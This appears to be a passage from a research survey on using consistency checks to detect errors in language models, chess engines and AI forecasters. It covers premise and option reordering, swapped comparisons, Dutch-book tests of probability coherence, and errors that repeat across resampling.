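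Every text began with a start marker to give the models something to predict the first token from. Without it, a forward model would leave out the 0.4 and give "red car" a probability of 0.5, while a backward model would leave out the 0.25 and give 0.8. Luo and colleagues found this mistake in several earlier studies that had reported differences between the two directions.

They compared the models by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Red car", with a probability of 0.20, has a perplexity of 1/√0.20, or 2.24. On 9,413 texts that the models had not trained on, the forward and backward models' perplexities had a correlation of 0.995. But the forward models had slightly lower perplexity, and the gap widened with model size. The scrambled models had much higher perplexity than either.

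Luo and colleagues trace these gaps to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Forward and backward models gave more weight to the nearest and most distant tokens than to those in between, whereas in scrambled models the weight generally fell with distance. The researchers attribute these differences to the models' design and to the training text, since scrambling separates words that belong together grammatically. This comparison of patterns doesn't prove that attention caused the gaps.

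The method is also far from a test of individual answers. Luo and colleagues suspect that such inconsistencies contribute to hallucination, but they didn't check whether texts with larger gaps contained more false statements. Forward and backward models were about equally good at telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. The method requires training a second model, and both models can assign a high probability to a common myth. Researchers can avoid the second model by applying the same rule to the probabilities stated in one model's event forecasts.

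### The order of premises

The statements "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true, whatever order they come in. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the order still affected the models of that time. On puzzles that needed twelve such rules, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof 96.5 percent of the time when the rules appeared in the order of the proof, and 76 to 84.5 percent of the time in other orders. Reversing the rules lowered the success rate of Google's PaLM 2-L from 88 to 57.5 percent. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and if the next rule didn't apply yet, they often made up the missing fact.

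The researchers also reordered the sentences of grade-school math problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it into $5 bills, ending up with 240 of them. All four models solved the original problem but failed when the sentence about losing ten bills "while getting home" came last. In one solution, the model subtracted the ten bills at the end and got 290.

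On 220 such problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent. Random reordering would probably have lowered accuracy less, because the researchers searched for orderings that made a model fail and kept those that didn't change the correct answer.

The published percentages also show that these reorderings would have been a poor check on the original answers. GPT-4-turbo solved about 186 problems in both versions, 21 only in the original version and one only in the reordered version, and it failed the other 12 in both. Each disagreement meant that at least one answer was wrong, but the error was usually in the answer to the reordered version. Someone using this check would have flagged 21 right answers and at most 13 wrong ones.

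Newer models handle shuffled premises better. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described lines of 4 to 1,024 people using statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked models whether one person was in front of another. Shuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording every statement in reverse, as in "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting.

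In their main comparison, they shuffled the statements and rewrote some of them. They report how often the model got both versions right, both wrong, or only one right, so we can calculate how well a changed answer would have identified errors in the original answers.

| Model | Original answers right | Answers that changed | Precision | Recall | AUROC of the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93% | 12% | 36% | 64% | 0.78 |
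| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 28% | 35% | 52% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 33% | 53% | 58% | 0.68 |

A changed answer was a warning sign for all three models, but most of the flagged answers from GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-27B were right. The AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the check works, because they combine short and long lines, and a check can score well partly by flagging the long ones. Average accuracy would not have shown most of these changes. GPT-5-mini was right 70 percent of the time on the original problems and 72 percent on the rewritten ones, yet a third of its answers changed.

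Reasoning removed nearly all of the inconsistency on lines of up to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions 79 percent of the time without reasoning and 99 percent at high reasoning effort. In a separate test with 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort was 94 percent on the original problems but only 65 percent on the rewritten ones.

Other studies of premise order report only averages, so they can't show which answers to distrust. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that shuffling the clues in puzzles lowered the accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, by 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), shuffling made one type of logic problem easier, apparently because the original order grouped statements in a misleading way. Order can matter much more when a model has to process many items at once. *Does Every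 Instance Count Equally?* (2026) arranged the items in deliberately different patterns, and every model's accuracy was at least 40 points higher on its best pattern than on its worst.

A model can also give the same answer for every order while processing the orders differently. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 small models lists of rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, in 50 orders, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). The more accurate models tended to have internal activations that differed more between orders. A check should therefore compare final answers, since differences inside the model aren't evidence of a mistake.

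### The order of answer options

Experimenters asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. It chose A, which was heat. When they rotated the options, it still chose A every time, although A now stood for electrical, solar or light. Its first answer was right only because heat happened to be listed first.

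*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, rotating the answer options. It measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's choice changes in at least one rotation. A question with *K* options has *K* rotations, and if the choice changes, at least one of the *K* answers is wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least the flip rate divided by *K*.

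*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) measured flip rates on MMLU, a broad academic test, and on a set of grade-school science questions.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | Science flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 30.0% |

GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU implies only that its average error rate is at least about 5 percent, while its measured error rate was 18 percent. Asking Llama to reason before answering raised its accuracy by 6.5 points but left its flip rate almost unchanged.

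Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy across combinations of model and benchmark, but this compares whole sets of answers, not individual ones. They also found that flips were concentrated on questions where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities, so anyone who can read those probabilities already has much of the information that reordering would provide.

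The most direct evidence on individual questions comes from *Maya a1* (Khan and Logesh, 2026), which studied Laya, a small and unusual model that scores each option instead of writing text. Laya's answer changed with the order on 26 percent of 951 questions. Its accuracy was 41.6 percent on those questions and 78.6 percent on the rest, so the unstable questions accounted for about half of its errors. Part of this difference is automatic, because a model that changes its answer can't be right in every order. Another language model supplied the answer key, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the key.

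Reordering was much worse at revealing wrong answers in *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), which tested models on questions about pictures. Rearranging the parts of a hint left 17 of a Qwen3 model's 18 wrong answers unchanged. Rewording the question and changing the letters of the options, without a hint, left 12 unchanged.

For the newest models, reordering the answer options may add little to asking the same question again. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models MMLU questions twice, either keeping the options in the same order or changing it.

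| Model | Answers that changed, same order | Answers that changed, different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference was larger than chance would explain only for GPT-6 Luna. For the other two models, a change after rotating the options would probably be random variation.

Developers can reduce order effects, but reordering the options then reveals fewer of the model's errors. One method asks each question in two opposite orders and picks the option with the highest combined probability. In Ok and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but also raised the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points. Khan and Logesh retrained Laya with a design that largely hides an option's position from the model. Its flip rate fell to 0.5 percent, but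 it was still wrong 14 percent of the time, so a reordering check would have missed nearly all of its errors.

### Swapped comparisons

If X and Y differ in size, "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" must have opposite answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of such questions about places, people, books, films and other subjects. The models reasoned step by step before answering yes or no.

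In one pair, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no again, this time reasoning that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Someone who saw only one of these arguments could find it reasonable.

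The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

| Model | Pairs counted | Model | Pairs counted |
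|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
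| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates count only contradictions that follow a systematic lean, so the models may have contradicted themselves more often than the table suggests. The lowest rates are also uncertain because one of the researchers reviewed a sample of the questions and found that about 2 percent still seemed ambiguous. Half of the models had rates lower than that.

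In about half of the counted pairs, a typical model contradicted itself by changing only the facts, for example by giving a film two different release dates. In about 18 percent, it kept the facts and changed only the argument, and in many of the rest it changed both. Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often settle on an answer first and then justify it. They acknowledge that a question's wording could instead affect which facts a model recalls, although that wouldn't explain the cases where the facts stayed the same.

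Swapping the items in a comparison gives unusually clear evidence about individual answers. A model can be asked whether X is larger than Y, and then whether Y is larger than X. If X and Y differ in size and the model gives the same answer to both questions, exactly one answer is wrong. If a user was equally likely to have asked either question first, the first answer will be wrong in half of these contradictions on average. The swap doesn't detect errors that come from a stable false belief. A model that wrongly believes X is larger than Y will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, and both answers will be wrong.

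Consistency didn't simply track accuracy in this study either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 were about equally accurate, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had four times the rate of counted pairs. Longer reasoning slightly raised its rate, partly because it declined to answer less often. With long reasoning, it declined at least once in ten attempts on 6.5 percent of the questions, compared with 27 percent with short reasoning.

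These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the order of two items can still affect newer models' answers. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) tested models on pairs of cases in both orders. In one set of conditions, the answer changed with the order for 10 percent of pairs with GPT-5.6 Terra, 19 percent with Qwen3.7-max and 41 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures don't show which answers were wrong, and some of GPT-5.6 Terra's changes may come from random sampling.

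### When order changes the question

Reordering is a fair test only if the order doesn't affect the meaning. In procedures, it usually does. Starting from 5, doubling and then adding 10 gives 20, but adding 10 and then doubling gives 30. Order also matters in stories when the reader has to infer the order of events from the order in which they are told. "She lost her job and moved to Leeds" suggests a different history from "She moved to Leeds and lost her job". Chen, Chi and colleagues therefore left out math problems whose sentences had to follow the order of events. They could move the sentence about Thomas's lost bills because the words "while getting home" still showed when he lost them.

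Whether an answer option makes sense can depend on its position too. "All of the above" makes no sense as the first option, and 78 of Hanna and Feng's 1,140 MMLU questions had an option of this kind. Someone who rotates the options should reword it, for example as "all of the other options", or leave the question out.

Comparisons aren't always reversible either. If two cities are the same size, the correct answer to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" is no. Arcuschin and colleagues required a minimum difference between the two values for this reason. They also avoided comparing longitudes near the 180-degree line, where "east of" and "west of" become ambiguous. In everyday language, even a statement that two things are the same can change meaning when reversed. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) gives the example "A mental illness is the same as a physical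 illness", which makes a different point from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness", so a model that accepts one and rejects the other isn't necessarily contradicting itself.

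## Consistency checks on chess evaluations and forecasts

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the right answers and could count how many flagged answers were wrong. A consistency check is more useful when nobody knows the answer yet, because a contradiction still reveals a mistake immediately. Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play, but for most positions no person or computer can work out which. Nobody can score a forecast until its deadline has passed.

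### Equivalent chess positions

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays chess far better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player whose turn it is, to 1, a certain win, with 0 for a draw. The researchers looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value, using four rules:

- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change the expected result.
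- Recommended move: ratings assume that both sides play their best moves, so making the move Leela recommends shouldn't change the expected result either.
- Swapped colours: if White and Black exchange positions, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same chances as before.
- Rotated board: only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction, so without them a position keeps its value when someone rotates or reflects the board.

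The first three checks each used 400,000 positions from master-level games, and the fourth used 200,000 randomly generated positions with eight pieces. Leela searched 400 nodes (positions it considers while looking ahead) for each rating, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount, after allowing for the change of turn.

| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
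|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated board | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Most of the gaps were small, but gaps of more than 0.5 appeared in roughly 180 of the rotated positions and 120 of the recommended moves. In each of these cases, at least one rating must be wrong by more than 0.25. In one case, from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move, but put the chance at zero once Black had made the move. The move was a blunder that allowed White to go for checkmate.

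Longer searches made Leela more consistent, but slowly. With a single node, which amounts to no search, 11.2 percent of recommended moves produced a gap above 0.25. This fell to 0.2 percent with 400 nodes and 0.03 percent with 3,200. That eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced the share with gaps above 0.05 only from 19.5 to 6.5 percent.

Random sampling rarely finds the worst positions, so the researchers also searched for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the positions with the largest gaps, then alters and combines them. With Leela searching 1,600 nodes, random sampling found gaps above 0.75 in 0.01 percent of rotated positions, while three runs of the genetic algorithm found them in 0.08 to 0.2 percent. A program that is rarely inconsistent on ordinary positions can therefore still have weaknesses that an opponent could search for.

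Programs of similar strength can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish, another leading chess program, to play about as well as Leela. One rated positions with a neural network, while the other used rules designed by chess experts and searched about fifty times as many positions to make up for its weaker ratings. The neural-network version had gaps above 0.5 on 1.1 percent of recommended moves, compared with 0.2 percent for the rule-based version.

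### What contradictory probabilities prove

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts, such as whether women will hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 53 percent of the questions, and GPT-4's on 11 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes misread the word "not", or interpreted the question correctly but gave the probability of the opposite event.

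We can calculate how much avoidable error such a contradiction proves. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance that an event will happen and, in a separate conversation, a 60 percent chance that it won't. Whatever happens, one forecast will have a squared error of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. The nearest pair of probabilities that adds up to 100 percent is 50 and 50, which has a total squared error of 0.50 either way. The contradiction therefore proves only that the model could have avoided 0.02 of the error. If the event is as unpredictable as a coin toss, no forecaster could expect a total below 0.50.

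More generally, let *a* be the stated probability of the event and *b* the stated probability of its opposite. The total squared error is

(*a* + *b* − 1)²/2 + the total squared error of the nearest consistent pair

We can calculate the first part immediately, but we can't calculate the second until we know whether the event happened. A model that gives 90 percent for an event and 10 percent for its opposite has no error in the first part. If the event doesn't happen, the model's total squared error is still 1.62, about three times that of the model that contradicted itself.

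Bruno de Finetti connected such contradictions to betting. Suppose a bookmaker uses the first model's probabilities as prices. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs $0.60, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the bookmaker one of each receives $1.20 and pays back $1 whatever happens, for a guaranteed profit of $0.20. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. A set of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution fits all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents de Finetti's theorem as the result that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it. A test that looks for every possible Dutch book will therefore find any contradiction in a set of probabilities, but it can't show that they are accurate.

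De Finetti also proved a version for squared error. If a set of probabilities is incoherent, the nearest coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens. This guarantee covers only the total, so an individual forecast can get worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least 1 percent of the vote and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least 5 percent. These forecasts are incoherent because every win by at least 5 percent is also a win by at least 1 percent. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45 percent for both. If the true probabilities are 40 and 30 percent, the correction worsens the first forecast, which was right, but improves the second by more.

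Researchers have used the same idea to combine the judgments of human forecasters. Joel Predd and colleagues looked for the coherent probabilities closest to those of a panel. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues asked each forecaster extra, logically related questions and gave more weight to forecasters whose own answers were more consistent. The resulting group forecasts were more accurate than a simple average.

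### Ten checks for AI forecasters

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) derived ten checks from the rules of probability. In the table, A, B and C are possible events.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) stays the same when the question is reworded |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) |
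| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
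| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

To compare violations of different rules, they measured each by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A bookmaker who never changed prices could lose an unlimited amount, so they assumed a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves an event's price from *p* to *p*′ gains ln *p*′ − ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*′) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't, where negative amounts are losses.

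In the earlier example, both prices start at 0.6, and the trader moves both to 0.5. The trader loses 0.182 on whichever outcome happens and gains 0.223 on the other, for a certain profit of 0.041. The general formula for the negation check is

profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

Paleka and colleagues counted a check as failed if a trader could make a profit of at least 0.01 from the model's probabilities, which is roughly the profit available from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. An error of the same size allows a larger profit near 0 or 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a profit of 0.057. This makes sense because the difference between chances of 1 and 11 percent matters much more in practice than the difference between 50 and 60 percent.

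A second measure compares each gap with the random variation expected from a consistent forecaster that estimated probabilities by running 400 simulations.

The test set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of them concerned events after the forecasters' training data ended, but the researchers already knew the outcomes, so they could also measure accuracy.

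GPT-4o then wrote the related questions. For checks that combine two events, a model first rated whether anyone would want to consider them together, to avoid questions such as what SpaceX would be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest rose. Another model call rejected sets of questions that didn't have the intended logical relationship. Each forecaster then answered every question separately.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1-preview. Most answered both directly and with chain-of-thought reasoning, which made 15 forecasters. The researchers gave each forecaster 500 sets of questions per check, except for o1-preview, which got 50 because of its cost.

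### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

The next table shows how often o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed each check. It also shows the correlation across forecasters between the average size of their violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, site questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
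|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
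| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. The negation check predicted accuracy well on the forecasting-site questions, but on the news questions the forecasters that were more consistent on it tended to be less accurate. With at most 15 forecasters, correlations below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance. The correlations exclude any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50 percent.

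Part of the relationship exists because better models do better on both the consistency checks and forecasting. The forecasters' error rates on part of the academic test MMLU also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, a little lower than the correlations for all ten checks together. These figures also compare forecasters, not individual forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues also published another 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, which can already reveal contradictions.

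### Repairing contradictory forecasts

If more consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve it. In an early attempt to do this, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of large negation gaps fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but the share of large differences between paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

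Paleka and colleagues tried a more systematic method called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it generates the related questions for one check, gets the model's probability for each, and replaces the original forecast with the one a profit-maximising trader would set. For the negation check, the new forecast falls between the original and the one implied by the model's answer to the opposite question. The process can run again on the corrected forecasts.

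The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. Without correction, the model failed the "and" check 20 percent of the time and had a Brier score of 0.185.

| Check used for the correction | Failures of that check, before | Failures of that check, after | Failures of the "and" check, after | Brier score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 43% | 9% | 65% | 0.201 |
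| Paraphrase | 27% | 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 27% | 20% | 5% | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation failures but made the forecasts less accurate and more contradictory in other ways. The other two corrections slightly improved accuracy, perhaps because they average several forecasts, which cancels some random error. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. They also pointed out that a forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. One round using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question. They estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

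The negation result is less surprising given that the mathematical guarantee covers only the total error on both questions. If a model is worse at forecasting the opposite of an event than the event itself, a compromise between the two forecasts can make the forecast for the event worse.

Data from Yuan and colleagues illustrate this for a newer forecaster, GPT-5.1, which searched the web and then answered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds questions about future events. It also answered related questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites. Applying the earlier formula to the published gaps shows that contradictions between the two sets of forecasts account for only about 7 percent of their combined squared error. Averaging each forecast with the one implied by its opposite would remove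 that 7 percent but leave the score on the original questions at about 0.152.

Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. Its input was GPT-5.1's probabilities for a group of related questions and the reasoning behind them. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions that lack one of its parts.

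| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% |
| Trained model | −9.3% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| Trained model, without the reward for consistency | −9.7% |
| Trained model, with ten forecasts for the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% |

The trained model removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency, depending on the measure, and improved accuracy. But most of the gain in accuracy seems to have come from reading the reasoning. Neither removing the reward for consistency nor replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts reduced accuracy by more than chance could explain. The difference between the trained model and the average of ten forecasts could also be due to chance. Contradictions can show where the evidence needs another look, but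 resolving them by arithmetic alone adds little information about the event.

Training a model for accuracy doesn't necessarily make it consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used the outcomes of forecasting questions to train Qwen3-8B. On the checks by Paleka and colleagues, the guaranteed profit from betting against the model's contradictory forecasts fell by 15 percent overall and by 75 percent on the "and" check, but rose by 46 percent on the negation check.

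### Contradictions in newer models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on stock returns. They showed each model a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 days, without naming the company. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges and asked for the probability of every combination of ranges, 14 in all, in separate conversations. A program then searched for the most profitable Dutch book against the whole set of answers.

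In one case, a model gave a 40 percent chance of a small loss, a 38.33 percent chance of a small gain, and an 81.67 percent chance of one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33 percent.

The models differed about a hundredfold in coherence. Making all 14 probabilities fit together would have required changing at least one of them by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Like the correlations Paleka and colleagues found, this correlation is across models, not individual forecasts. Some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training, which would improve their accuracy scores.

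Randomness explained little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer in all five runs 95 percent of the time. Irrelevant information had a larger effect. The model became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. The largest effects came from notes in which the user expressed optimism about the stock, or guessed a probability of 70 percent while admitting to knowing little about forecasting. Some of these increased incoherence about tenfold.

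Contradictions are much rarer when a model can see how the questions are related. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested were highly consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 or above $220,000. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. But agreement between answers given together is weaker evidence that they are right, because the model can make them match.

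## Errors that stay the same however the question is asked

A check that compares answers can't catch a mistake that appears in all of them. Tan and colleagues counted such mistakes and tested whether other methods detect them. They took a model's greedy answer to each question, then sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. In the rest of this section, "repeated errors" means these self-consistent errors, and "varying errors" means all other wrong answers.

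Requiring 15 matches is strict. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95 percent of the time has only a 46 percent chance of giving it 15 times in a row. But the low temperature makes matches more likely. In the earlier example of two tokens, it raised the likelier one's probability from 0.8 to 0.94. If that token were a wrong answer, the chance of 15 matches would rise from 4 to 40 percent. Some repeated errors would therefore vary if the model sampled at a higher temperature.

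### Larger models repeat a larger share of their errors

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models on a trivia benchmark and a science benchmark. The Qwen models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama models had 1 to 70 billion. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This makes resampling less useful as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying and 5 repeated errors per hundred questions, and a large one makes 10 varying and 5 repeated. A check that caught every varying error and no repeated ones would find 86 percent of the small model's errors but only 67 percent of the large model's.

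Larger models may correct some of the errors that smaller ones repeat and begin to repeat others that used to vary, which could keep the count steady. Mistakes in the answer key could also keep the count up, because a model that consistently gives the right answer would be marked wrong every time. Ding found signs of this in GPQA, including a question that models consistently answered against the key. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their automatic marks with human judgments and found one disagreement, but that comparison tests the marking, not the key.

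### What detects a repeated error?

For each of four models and both benchmarks, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one mixing right answers with only repeated errors and the other mixing right answers with only varying errors. The table gives the average AUROC of several detectors. A truth probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations for answers already marked right or wrong.

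| Detector | Repeated errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Truth probe, trained on the other benchmark | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Truth probe, trained on the same benchmark | 0.81 | 0.91 |

In the individual tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors and between 0.82 and 0.92 on varying ones. The low scores are largely a result of how the researchers selected the repeated errors. They chose errors where the sampled answers all agreed, and semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ. If every wrong answer has an entropy of zero, none can rank as more suspect than a right answer. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5. Some scores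 are slightly higher because a new set of samples may vary a little. The same kind of selection raises the scores on varying errors.

The drop in the truth probes' scores is more informative, because nobody used the probes to choose the test questions. Even after training on repeated errors, a probe was worse at telling them apart from right answers than it was with varying errors, so repeated errors seem to resemble right answers inside the model as well. Part of this drop may come from how the errors were selected, because a probe that partly measures the model's confidence will do worse on errors chosen for being confident.

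### Can a new decomposition break a repeated error?

Changing the instructions around a question often leaves the error in place. The participants in Ding's study each wrote their own prompts, so the results show whether an error persisted across different wordings. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who tried the question. An answer counted as confident and wrong if at least 80 percent of the samples agreed and at most 30 percent were right.

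Breaking the question into parts can expose a repeated error if it comes from a faulty method, as with Henry's ride, but not if it comes from a false belief about a fact that every breakdown needs.

The table uses figures from Madhwal and colleagues to show how often sub-questions exposed GPT-5.1 errors that resampling had missed. These results use the lenient resampling rule described earlier, which accepted any answer that appeared at least four times in seven samples. The last row is calculated from the other two, assuming that sub-questions also caught every error that resampling caught. If they didn't, the true share is higher.

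| GPT-5.1's wrong answers | Bamboogle | FRAMES | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by resampling | 18% | 12% | 15% | 5% |
| Caught by sub-questions | 63% | 52% | 32% | 59% |
| Missed by resampling but caught by sub-questions, minimum share | 55% | 45% | 20% | 57% |

Breaking the questions into sub-questions revealed many errors that most of the seven samples had repeated. However, resampling would have caught more errors under a stricter rule, and the Bamboogle figures are based on only about 19 wrong answers.

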